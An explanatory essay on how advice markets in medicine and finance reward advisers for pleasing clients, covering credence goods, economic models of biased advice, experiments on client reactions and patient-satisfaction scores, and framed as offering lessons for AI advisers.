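# When advice markets reward pleasing the client: the record in medicine, finance and consulting, and what it offers for AI advisers

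## Why is it hard for a client to tell good advice from bad?

An advice market is any trade in which people give money, custom or attention in exchange for someone else's judgement about what they should do. Doctors, financial advisers, lawyers and management consultants work in such markets, as do the companies that now run AI advisers, which are AI systems that people consult about their own decisions. Clients go to an adviser because the adviser knows something they do not, but this also makes the advice hard for them to check. An adviser can therefore prosper by giving bad advice that sounds good.

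A patient with a bad cold asks a doctor for an antibiotic. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the drug will not shorten the illness. It may upset the patient's stomach, and needless courses help resistant bacteria spread. Explaining this takes a while and may leave the patient feeling brushed off, whereas writing the prescription takes a minute and leaves the patient content. The cold goes away in a week or so either way, so the patient cannot judge the advice by the recovery. A patient who got the pills credits them, thinks well of the doctor and will probably ask for them again next winter, while one who got the explanation remembers being miserable for a week and thinks the doctor did nothing to help.

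The doctor who writes that prescription to keep the patient happy is client-pleasing, which means shading advice towards what the client wants to hear because the client's approval is the adviser's reward. Two other failures are conflicted loyalty, where the adviser shades advice towards their own interest or a third party's, and honest error, where the adviser sincerely believes in bad advice. The client has the same difficulty spotting all three.

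### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, after trying them. The economist Phillip Nelson described these two classes in 1970, and the examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the class that matters for advice, credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving them.

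Decades later, Karni restated the idea with Yen-Lin Chiu in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020). They explain that a customer can usually tell afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. The difficulty arises because the seller knows more than the customer, and because it is cheaper to have one person both diagnose the problem and fix it, so the person who decides what the customer needs also sells it.

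Car repair is the standard illustration. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. Undertreatment is replacing only a gasket when the cooler is broken, so that the leak comes back after some days. Overtreatment is fitting a new cooler when the car needed only a gasket. Overcharging is fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. The owner can detect only undertreatment, and only once the leak returns, because in the other two cases the car runs perfectly and the owner is satisfied.

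Results can mislead in both directions. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels fine. But a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up and the dentist did nothing wrong.

In a Swiss field experiment reviewed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended treatment. An ordinary patient given that advice would have had the work done, found the tooth in good order afterwards and had no reason to complain. Medical knowledge does seem to affect what treatment people get. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites another Swiss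 study, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also differ from other families in health and habits, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

Advice is an especially pure credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the folk wisdom that a car owner should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part proves that the mechanic did the work, and an owner who knows something about cars can see whether it was worn. A client who receives a retirement plan or a corporate strategy has no comparable evidence to inspect.

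### Why outcomes teach clients so little

Clients often learn whether advice was good too late to use the lesson. Diners can judge a restaurant by eating there, but a forty-year-old who puts savings into the wrong fund may not find out until sixty-five, when the adviser has also retired.

Chance also makes it hard to judge an adviser by results. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound adviser's recommendations turn out well 70% of the time and a poor adviser's 50% of the time, and that a client thinks the two kinds equally likely. After one good result, the probability that the adviser is sound rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. After three good results in a row it is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.5³), or about 73%, which still leaves a better than one in four chance that the adviser is poor. Few people get three tries. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted in *Uncertainty and the Welfare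 Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that buyers of most goods can learn from their own or other people's experience because there are enough trials, but that in severe illness there generally are not. The same is largely true of choosing a pension or merging two companies.

Even a long record would leave a gap, because the value of advice is a difference:

benefit of the advice = what happened after the client followed it − what would have happened otherwise

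The client sees what happens after following the advice, but never what would have happened without it. The patient with the cold takes an antibiotic and recovers, but would have done nearly as well or slightly better without it, so the drug did no good or slight harm. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so improvement often follows whatever the adviser recommends. A company that merges on a consultant's advice cannot observe how it would have done without the merger.

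Clients can mistake poor advice for good, as a study by Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), shows. For its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), ASIC graded advice that 64 people had received about planning for retirement. It rated 39% of the examples poor, 58% adequate and 3%, or two examples, good. Of the clients themselves, 86% rated their advice as good quality and 5% as poor, according to the investment site InvestSMART. Rounded to whole clients, 25 received poor advice and only nine did not rate their advice as good, so at least 16 of the 25 must have rated poor advice as good. The sample is small, and the grades reflect ASIC's view of the advice at the time, before anyone could know how the retirements would turn out. Clients don't know that either when they choose an adviser.

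Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to test the expert's against. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and must decide which of two eyewitnesses to believe. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Clients use similar indirect evidence when they check an adviser's credentials or ask other people about the adviser.

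Advisers can easily manufacture some of that evidence. In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew and colleagues (2018) ran an online experiment with real incentives in which people chose between financial advisers whose advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad. People more often followed an adviser who gave the good advice first. *Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes how an adviser can make a good first impression by confirming the client's own views on investing before giving poor advice. Past experience helped participants somewhat. Still, people who cannot check advice directly seem to take agreement with themselves as a sign of competence, which benefits advisers who flatter.

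### Arrow's argument: trust in place of inspection

Arrow wanted to explain why American medicine differed so much from other businesses. Doctors hardly advertised and did not openly compete on price, and for-profit hospitals held only about 3% of beds in 1958. The public expected a doctor's advice about further treatment, unlike a salesman's, to be free of self-interest.

His explanation starts from the fact that buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it. A patient who could fully assess a doctor's judgement would not need the doctor. In an ideal world, patients would insure against treatment that fails, or pay doctors by results, and would then have no reason to worry that the doctor knows more than they do. Such insurance barely exists. An insurer cannot tell whether a bad result was avoidable, so cover weakens the incentive to avoid it, and doctors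 would be reluctant to take on the risk of being paid by results.

Patients want some guarantee that the doctor is using superior knowledge on their behalf. In Arrow's account, they get a relationship of trust, which the doctor has a social obligation to honour. That obligation is part of what the doctor sells, though the patient cannot inspect it. It also explains why doctors avoid appearing to chase income, since doing so would undermine the belief that makes patients willing to let them decide. Arrow added that when doctors certify illness for courts or employers, people expect the doctor's concern for accurate information to outweigh the "desire to please his customers".

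He did not think the norm always prevented client-pleasing. In 1963 he observed that when insurance pays the bill, doctors may find it convenient, or "pleasing to their patients", to prescribe more expensive drugs, private nurses and more frequent treatment.

Other economists took a less flattering view of doctors. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets attributed doctors' high incomes to restricted entry, and Reuben Kessel thought that charging rich patients more than poor ones was monopoly behaviour. Arrow granted that existing doctors gain from restrictions, but doubted that their interest alone could have produced the public pressure for them. Both accounts can be true, since a rule that reassures patients can also enrich doctors. In a later retrospective, excerpted by the libertarian Cato Institute, the economist James C. Robinson found it ironic that Arrow set out this view of the trusted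 professional just before a "massive and largely successful assault" on it. The critics denied that patients must rely on their doctors' benevolence. Arrow's argument explains why clients would want advisers to hold such norms, but it can't show how well advisers follow them when they could earn more by breaking them.

### How advisers earn their money

The strength and direction of that pull depend on the form of payment.

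| Form of payment | The adviser gains by | Pull on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each service | providing more services | towards more visits, tests or projects |
| Commission from a product's seller | selling what pays most commission | towards those products |
| Salary | satisfying the employer | towards the employer's aims, whatever they are |
| Ratings | pleasing the client when the client gives the score | towards agreeable advice |
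| Repeat custom | keeping the client | towards whatever the client takes for quality |

Fixed payments do not remove the adviser's conflict of interest. Arrow noted that under prepayment, where a patient pays a medical group in advance for all care, the group has the strongest incentive to keep costs down. This protects the patient from needless treatment but may leave them with too little care.

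Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when prices alone would keep an expert honest. Customers must be alike, they must stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and either they can verify which service they received or the expert is liable for an insufficient repair. If customers can verify the service, competition leads the expert to earn the same profit on each one. A mechanic who makes as much on a gasket as on a cooler has no reason to lie about which of them the car needs. Chiu and Karni modelled a market in which customers differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them, and may leave after the diagnosis. They found that no equilibrium was free of fraud. The results differ because Chiu and Karni dropped the first two conditions, and real clients are more like the customers in their model.

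Equal profit margins would not fix the problem in the antibiotic example, because the doctor makes no money on the pills and gains only the patient's goodwill.

Goodwill matters most where advisers depend on ratings or repeat custom. In ordinary trade, the prospect of repeat custom helps keep sellers honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied sellers who keep their promises only because customers could otherwise end the relationship. They thought this most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. But customers can judge that taste for themselves, whereas a client who cannot tell sound advice from unsound may leave the adviser who brought bad news and stay with the one who did not.

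### Licensing, fiduciary duty and malpractice liability

Neither the client's judgement nor the usual forms of payment can guarantee sound advice, so the law adds correctives, which are rules or arrangements meant to make advice sounder than the market alone would. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) sets out the main ones for the professions.

To ensure competence, licensing legally requires people to get permission, usually through training and examination, before they give a particular kind of advice. Arrow distinguished it from certification, in which the state or a private body vouches for some practitioners and the rest may work without the label.

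Haupt explains that the law imposes fiduciary duties on professionals because they know so much more than their clients. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. It consists of a duty of loyalty, which forbids the adviser to profit at the client's expense, and a duty of care, which requires competent and diligent work. The law also imposes the duty of care on many people who are not fiduciaries. A doctor would breach the duty of loyalty by prescribing a drug in return for a payment from its manufacturer, and the duty of care by prescribing it without asking about allergies.

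Malpractice liability is a professional's legal responsibility to pay for harm caused by work below the accepted standard. Courts take that standard from the profession's own practice and compare the advice with what competent colleagues would have given, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a case. A patient who had a severe allergic reaction to a needless antibiotic might have a claim, but one who took the pills and got better has no injury to sue over and most likely doesn't know the advice was bad.

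## How does pleasing a client differ from betraying one?

The same bad advice can come from an adviser who wants to please the client, one who wants to profit at the client's expense, or one who is simply wrong. Suppose a sixty-year-old wants to move her retirement savings into a technology fund that has doubled in two years. She consults three advisers, and all of them tell her to go ahead.

Suppose three advisers recommend the same technology fund to a client who is about to retire. The first charges a flat yearly fee and thinks the fund is much too risky for her, but she is excited about it, and the adviser expects that a warning would annoy her and might lose the account. This is client-pleasing. The second thinks she would do better in a cheap index fund, which holds the whole market, but the technology fund's manager pays the adviser a 3% commission on every sale. This is conflicted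 loyalty. The third has put their own savings into the technology fund and expects it to double again, so the recommendation is an honest error.

Only the adviser on commission has betrayed the client. The adviser who wanted to please her also withheld their real opinion, but she might well say that they gave her what she came for. She will probably find it reassuring that three professionals agree.

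What separates the cases is what would make each adviser say something else.

| Failure | Would the advice change if the commission went? | Would it change if the client could not rate the adviser or leave? | Would it change if the adviser were choosing for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pleasing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicted loyalty | Yes | No, or it would get worse | Yes |
| Honest error | No | No | No |

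An adviser on commission could give worse advice if the client were unable to leave, because such advisers are restrained partly by the fear of losing clients. When advisers ask what they would choose for themselves, they have to imagine having the client's age, savings and aims, because a rich thirty-year-old adviser may sensibly hold a fund that would be reckless for the client.

The answers matter because each failure needs a different remedy. Banning commissions would change the advice of only one of the three advisers, and better training might change another's.

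These tests are thought experiments, but researchers can sometimes approximate them, for example by comparing advice before and after a commission ban, or by checking whether advisers invest as they advise. *Costly Financial Advice* points out that people who believe in picking winning funds may also be the ones who become financial advisers. They would recommend such funds even if nobody paid them to. The failures can also become harder to tell apart over time. An adviser who has spent twenty years telling clients what they like to hear may have come to believe it. That counts as honest error under these tests, even though a wish to please produced it.

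### When the client's mistake also pays the adviser

Pleasing the client and profiting from the client often call for the same advice. *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from the behavioural-science non-profit ideas42, sorts investment strategies by whether they help or harm the client and the adviser. Chasing returns, or buying whichever funds did best lately, harms the client and benefits the adviser. Holding a lot of shares in one's own employer harms both. The client could lose job and savings together, and the adviser presumably earns little while the money stays there. A diversified portfolio with low fees is good for the client and bad for the adviser.

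When a client wants to chase returns, an adviser can both please the client and earn more by agreeing. Without the commission, the adviser might still agree in order to keep the client. If the client couldn't leave, the adviser might still agree in order to earn the commission. Removing either motive alone would then leave the advice unchanged, as it does when the adviser has made an honest error. The advice would change only if both motives were removed at once.

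The other portfolios are more revealing, because the wish to please and the wish to earn lead to different advice. An adviser who mainly wants to please will leave the employer's shares alone and praise the low-fee portfolio, while one who mainly wants to earn will find fault with both. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2025) cites an undercover study of American advisers by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, which found that advisers corrected clients' misconceptions only when doing so made the advisers money. If so, profit outweighed the wish to please when the two conflicted.

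### Advisers with interests of their own

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a client can learn from an adviser whose interests differ from the client's. The adviser knows something the client does not and sends a message, and the client then decides what to do. Both care about the decision but want somewhat different things, and the client knows this and allows for it when interpreting the message.

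Suppose the right share of a client's savings to hold in stocks is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%. The adviser learns the right figure but wants the client to hold 10 percentage points more. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between what the client holds and the share that person prefers, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

If the client believed exact figures, an adviser who saw 40% would say 50%. The client would learn to subtract ten points, the adviser would add another ten to compensate, and soon the client could learn nothing from the figures.

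A client can still believe vague advice. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the right figure is below 30% and "high" when it is above. A client who hears "low" picks 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" picks 65%. An adviser who sees exactly 30% would like the client to pick 40%, which is 25 points from either choice, so neither word suits the adviser better. An adviser who sees a lower figure does better by saying "low", and one who sees a higher figure by saying "high", so the client can believe both words.

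If the adviser wanted only 5 points more than the right share, the advice could tell the client which of three ranges contained that share. If the adviser wanted 25 points more, the client would learn nothing from the advice. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice in their model always takes this form: the adviser in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the client does better on average the closer the two parties' preferences are. The adviser doesn't gain from the conflict either, because a client who expects the bias corrects for it, which leaves both with a cruder decision.

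Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, put commissions into a model of this kind. An adviser can recommend product A or product B, and believes with probability q that A suits the client better. The adviser earns a commission f_A or f_B, and bears a cost ρ if the client buys the unsuitable product. That cost may come from liability, a damaged reputation, a professional code or a bad conscience. The adviser therefore compares:

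payoff from recommending A = f_A − ρ(1 − q)

payoff from recommending B = f_B − ρq

The two are equal when q reaches the cut-off

q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2ρ

and the adviser recommends A whenever q is above it. With equal commissions the cut-off is one half, so the client hears about whichever product is more likely to suit. Suppose instead that A pays $300, B pays $100, and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $1,000. The cut-off falls to 0.4. If an unsuitable sale costs only $400, it falls to 0.25, and the adviser will recommend A even when B is almost three times as likely to be right.

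Wary clients expect the bias and will pay less for a product that advisers push too readily, so its maker has a reason to keep a disclosed commission low. Naive clients think the cut-off is one half whatever the commissions are. The maker can therefore charge them a higher price and use some of it to pay a larger commission. Competition doesn't protect them, because a rival who charged openly for honest advice would look to them like a worse deal. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, more than half of whom thought that financial advisers, or the staff of the company selling the product, gave completely independent advice.

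Commissions can also have benefits in this account. More efficient firms can afford to pay higher commissions, which can steer clients towards products that cost less to provide. *How (not) to pay for advice* (2012), a companion paper by the same economists, shows that when clients are wary, a commission can also encourage the adviser to find out which product suits them.

Only the cost ρ keeps the adviser honest when commissions differ. Inderst and Ottaviani expect it to be high in competitive markets, where dissatisfied clients can take their business elsewhere. But the threat of losing clients helps only if they leave over unsuitable advice rather than unwelcome advice.

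### Advisers who want to look competent

An adviser can have a reason to agree even with a client who wants only the truth. Someone whose thermometer reads 35°C on a cool morning will doubt the thermometer, and a client may likewise doubt an adviser whose advice seems improbable. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies this idea to newspapers. Readers who are unsure which newspapers are accurate will trust one less if its reports seem improbable, so a newspaper that wants to look accurate slants its reports towards what readers already believe.

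Suppose a client is choosing between options A and B and thinks there is a 70% chance that A is right. Half of all advisers are always right, and the other half are right 80% of the time. The client can't tell them apart, takes every report as honest, and never learns which option was right.

An adviser who is always right will report A with probability 0.7. A weaker adviser who reports honestly will say A when A is right and the evidence is good, or when B is right and the evidence misleads, which comes to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The client can now update the belief, which started at 0.50, that this adviser is one of the better ones:

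after a report of A: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.62) = 0.53

after a report of B: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.38) = 0.44

Agreeing with the client helps the adviser's reputation a little, and disagreeing hurts it more. The client is reasoning correctly, because weaker advisers do report B too often.

When a weaker adviser's evidence points to B, the probability that B is right, allowing for the client's good reasons to favour A, is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.63. The adviser ought to say B, but would look better by saying A. A weaker adviser who always says A is right 70% of the time, as often as the client would be without advice, whereas an honest one is right 80% of the time. Removing commissions would not solve this problem, because no commission is involved.

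Things change if the client later sees the outcome. An adviser who turns out wrong can't be one of the better ones, so their reputation falls to zero. For one who turns out right, it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.56. The weaker adviser with evidence for B can then expect:

by reporting B: 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35

by reporting A: 0.37 × 0.56 = 0.20

The adviser now does better by being honest, even if clients learn the outcome only some of the time, as long as that is more than about 38% of cases. Clients who ask whether it will rain tomorrow find out far more often than that, but those who ask about a pension or a merger probably don't, for the same reasons that make advice a credence good.

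A client who suspects that weaker advisers hide inconvenient evidence will give more credit to anyone who reports B. In this example, agreeing is the better choice only until weaker advisers hide about one in five of their findings for B, so the client's suspicion limits the problem but doesn't end it.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Looking into crystal balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023), participants played either experts who wanted to seem well informed or assessors who judged them. The experts often misreported what they knew, even where the theory allowed for honest reporting. They were more truthful when the answer was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. In the example above, if the client thought A and B equally likely, neither report would count against the adviser. The assessors had trouble working out what the experts were doing. In Bocconi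 University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari suggests that people should judge experts by how accurate they later prove to be, not by the advice itself.

### Do clients punish unwelcome advice?

The reputation model works only if clients think less of an adviser who contradicts them. Schoar and Sun tested a similar idea in an experiment at MIT and Harvard between June and November 2012, reported in a December 2025 paper. They first asked 501 people from the Boston area to rank what matters in investing, and used the answers to class them as favouring either active investing (picking stocks and timing the market) or passive investing (holding diversified funds with low fees). Each person then watched a randomly assigned video of four to six minutes in which an actor, playing a financial adviser, recommended one of the two approaches. Real advisers had helped with the scripts.

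People rated advice 0.64 points lower on a 9-point scale when it contradicted their earlier view, a modest gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The ratings measured how far they agreed with the recommendation, so some of the gap may only reflect the opinion they already held. But a separate question about how convincing the advice was gave similar results.

The penalty also fell more on the advice than on the adviser. Participants found advisers who contradicted them just as likeable and competent as those who agreed with them. They were not clearly less willing overall to return to such an adviser with their own money, though financially literate people were less willing to return to one who recommended active funds. In the reputation model, the adviser panders to protect exactly these judgements.

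Participants did not ignore what they disliked hearing, either. Schoar and Sun scored beliefs from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive). Among people who had favoured active investing, those who watched the passive video moved 3.1 points further towards passive investing than those who watched the active one. Among those who had favoured passive funds, the active video moved beliefs 1.6 points the other way. Participants also chose a fund in which they might win a $3,000 prize. Among those who had favoured active investing, the passive video raised the share choosing an index fund by 58 percentage points.

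The size of the penalty depended on financial literacy, which Schoar and Sun measured with eight questions. People who got at least six right marked advice that contradicted their views down by 1.20 points. Among the rest, the penalty was 0.21 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the literate group's resistance looks like good judgement. Those who already favoured passive funds rated the active video about two points below the passive one, and so rejected the advice that is worse according to most academic research. Those who favoured active investing rated the two about equally. But the penalty was also larger among literate people who overestimated their knowledge relative to their test scores.

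Less literate participants were easy to persuade in either direction. An adviser would have lost little by telling them an unwelcome truth, which weakens the excuse that clients won't accept it. But the active video swayed them about as much as the passive one, so they were also easy to mislead. On this evidence, the pressure to please comes mainly from clients who know something about the subject. For clients who don't, an adviser's conflicting loyalties are the greater danger.

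Less literate clients could at least judge an adviser's incentives when they couldn't judge the advice. Some of the videos, again chosen at random, mentioned how the adviser was paid. Participants rated advice from an adviser on a flat fee about 0.55 points higher than advice from one on commission, and it changed their beliefs more. The difference was larger among the less literate.

The participants were mostly graduates who watched a stranger on a screen for a few minutes. A client who has paid the same adviser for ten years, or has already boasted to friends about the technology fund, may react worse to being contradicted.

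A later experiment found no penalty for advice that went against the odds. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar of ten, six or seven of them green and the rest blue. A robot adviser gave them free advice on one guess, and they could then pay for its advice on the next. The robot was equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. With seven green balls, a robot that says "blue" has only a 0.38 chance of being perfect, against 0.58 for one that says "green", and its further advice is not worth buying. Participants bought advice just as often after "blue" as after "green", and about half of them did not change their opinion of the robot.

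Schoar and Sun's participants had their own opinions about investing, whereas people have no such attachment to views about green balls. The difference between the results suggests that people resist contradiction more because they are attached to their views than because they reason carefully about the adviser's competence. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Neither gives much support to the idea that clients think an adviser less able for disagreeing with them. Advisers may still pander if they expect to suffer for their candour, and those who never contradict anyone will not find out that the fear was exaggerated.

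### Competition and confidence

Clients may also want the adviser to sound sure. An adviser can please them by leaving out doubts that ought to accompany the recommendation, without changing the recommendation.

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers selling their advice expressed more confidence than their accuracy justified, which helped them sell. Competition for customers made the overconfidence worse, even when some advisers were better than others. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, relaying a 2009 *New Scientist* report, describes Moore's experiment. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. Confident advisers sold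 more, and the advisers' answers grew more precise as the rounds went on. This trend disappeared when buyers faced a single adviser and only had to decide whether to buy.

Buyers did learn from results, and in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. That fits poorly with the more hopeful part of the reputation model, in which Gentzkow and Shapiro expected competition between newspapers to reduce slant because independent outlets can expose one another's mistakes. In the weight-guessing market, buyers could see advisers' mistakes, and competition still rewarded confidence more than accuracy.

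Trusting a confident adviser can be reasonable because, as Moore pointed out, people tend to give narrower estimates on subjects they know well. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. An adviser who admits doubt may therefore keep the more reflective clients and lose some of the others.

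### Deferring to the client's values

An adviser who gives way to a client may be doing the job properly, because advice has to serve some aim and the client is entitled to choose it. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, neither product is best for everyone. The right pension depends on how many years the client has left to work and how much risk they can tolerate, so the adviser has to ask and accept the answer. Similarly, a patient with advanced cancer who prefers six months at home to a year in and out of hospital has made no medical mistake. A doctor who hears this and stops arguing for more chemotherapy is right to change the advice to suit the patient. Advisers who refuse to make such changes may only be substituting their own values for the client's.

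This defence covers the client's aims but not their beliefs about facts. Take the client who holds too many shares in their employer. If they say, "I helped build this company, I want to own part of it, and I could afford to lose the money," the adviser can reasonably leave the shares alone. If they say, "These shares are safe because I know the company," they are wrong about the risk, and agreeing with them is client-pleasing. The patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold is usually wrong about the facts too.

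Clients mix the two kinds of reason, and few say which they are giving. An adviser who wants to respect a client's choice therefore has to tell them at least once what they are likely to lose by it. A client who still wants the technology fund after hearing how much of her pension she could lose has made her own decision, which she could not have done if the adviser had kept quiet to avoid annoying her.

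A harder case is the adviser who shades the advice for the client's own good. For example, an adviser might think a client should save 20% of their income but recommend 10% because the client would dismiss the higher figure as absurd. Ballyk's *Paternalistic Persuasion* models advisers who face this problem and look for the most beneficial recommendation that people would accept. The advice leans towards what the client wants to hear, yet the adviser would give it even if the client could neither rate them nor leave. It may still mislead the client into believing that 10% is enough. The adviser could mention both figures, but the client might then give up on saving altogether. To an observer, this kind of tact looks exactly like client-pleasing, and an adviser who softens the truth to keep a client can easily believe that it was for the client's sake.

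## Have patient satisfaction scores led doctors to prescribe badly?

Many American hospitals and medical groups ask patients to rate their care, and the ratings affect what hospitals and doctors earn. A doctor who refuses an antibiotic may therefore lose income as well as the patient's goodwill. Critics say the scores have made client-pleasing widespread, and some suspect patients have died as a result. There is strong evidence that doctors prescribe more when patients ask them to, but mixed evidence on whether refusing lowers a doctor's ratings. There is little evidence on whether tying pay to ratings makes treatment worse, and only weak evidence on whether satisfied patients die sooner.

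### How ratings came to affect pay

In 2007 the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released a survey that asks patients about their experiences with doctors and staff. The agency designed it to help improve care. According to *(Dis)Incentivizing Patient Satisfaction Metrics*, many organisations now also use the results to help set doctors' pay.

Hospitals have a separate survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, adjusts its payments to hospitals using a performance score. The survey made up 30% of that score in the 2014 fiscal year (Hays 2015, *Can patients be satisfied to death*). The survey covers the whole hospital stay, so it is a poor guide to any one doctor. Some health systems break the results down by doctor anyway and offer incentives for improving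 them.

Hays defends the surveys by arguing that patients are the best source of information about whether a doctor communicates well, whether the staff are polite and how easy it is to get care. These are experience goods, which patients can judge after a visit, but the need for a drug is a credence good, which they may be unable to judge even after taking it. An overall rating combines both, so a doctor might get a high rating for good manners or for a needless prescription.

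### Do requests change what doctors prescribe?

For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to take part, but the actors came unannounced. In some visits the actors presented symptoms of major depression, and in others those of adjustment disorder, a low mood that follows a stressful event and usually passes. The researchers randomly assigned the actors to ask for a brand of antidepressant by name, ask about medication in general, or make no request, each in about a third of the visits.

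| The actor's request | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant for a passing low mood | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Doctor offered acceptable first care for major depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named brand | 55% | 53% | 90% |
| Medication in general | 39% | 76% | 98% |
| None | 10% | 31% | 56% |

When actors posing as patients described a passing low mood, asking for a drug by brand name raised their chance of being prescribed one from 10% to 55%. The requests were assigned at random, so the request itself very probably explains the difference. Doctors suspected that they had seen an actor in only 13% of visits.

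Requests also improved care when the actors portrayed major depression. Kravitz and colleagues counted initial care as acceptable if the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, referred the patient to a mental health specialist or arranged a follow-up within two weeks. Nearly half of the actors who portrayed major depression and asked for nothing got none of these. If doctors had ignored all requests, they would have prescribed fewer needless drugs but left more depression untreated.

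A request can inform a doctor as well as put pressure on them. Someone who asks about antidepressants shows that they think they may be depressed, and a sensible doctor will take that into account. When the request was general, doctors were about twice as likely to prescribe for major depression as for a passing low mood. When it named a brand, they prescribed equally often for both, as if the brand name had replaced a diagnosis. Consistent with this reading, a later analysis, *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006), found that doctors evaluated patients more thoroughly after a general request than after a request for a brand or no request.

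The experiment does not show why the doctors agreed. They may have wanted to please the patient or finish the visit, or they may have mistakenly believed the drug would help.

Doctors also act on what they believe patients want, even when patients have not asked for it. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome*, a study of outpatients with coughs in several countries, found that patients who asked for antibiotics were no more likely to get them than those who did not. But the odds of a prescription were about 12 times as high when the doctor believed that the patient wanted one. Some doctors may have prescribed first and then remembered the patient as wanting antibiotics, so the true effect is probably smaller.

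Doctors interviewed about sinus infections for *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts* called patients' expectations the most important non-clinical influence on their antibiotic prescribing. One described working people who spend up to $50 on a visit and are angry when they are only told to rinse their sinuses.

### Does refusing lower a doctor's ratings?

The best-known evidence that satisfaction scores have led doctors to prescribe badly comes from an American telemedicine service, where Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 visits for respiratory infections. Viruses usually cause these infections, but NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) reports that patients received antibiotics in 66% of visits. Some doctors prescribed them to 19% of their patients and others to 90%, and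 those who prescribed more got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. No doctor in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction, and nearly all doctors in the top tenth for satisfaction prescribed antibiotics in more than three-quarters of visits.

A correlation of 0.41 means that prescribing rates could account for about 17% of the variation in doctors' ratings (0.41² = 0.17). NEJM Journal Watch notes that the study included only 85 doctors. Those who prescribed freely may also have been more agreeable in other ways, and the correlation can't separate the two effects. Still, Journal Watch mentions an earlier study comparing immediate antibiotics, delayed antibiotics and none, in which patients who got them immediately were more often very satisfied but recovered no better.

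Jerant, Fenton and colleagues studied refusals directly in 1,319 visits by 1,141 adults to 56 family doctors at one Californian medical centre (summarised in I.M. Matters' *Denial of some patient requests, but not others*, 2017). Patients made at least one request in 68% of visits, and doctors granted 85% of requests. The researchers compared patients' satisfaction after a refusal with satisfaction after the doctor granted the same kind of request.

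| Request refused | Change in satisfaction, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| New drug other than an antibiotic or painkiller | −20 |
| Referral | −20 |
| Pain medication | −11 |
| Laboratory test | −9 |
| Antibiotic, X-ray or other scan, other test | No significant change |

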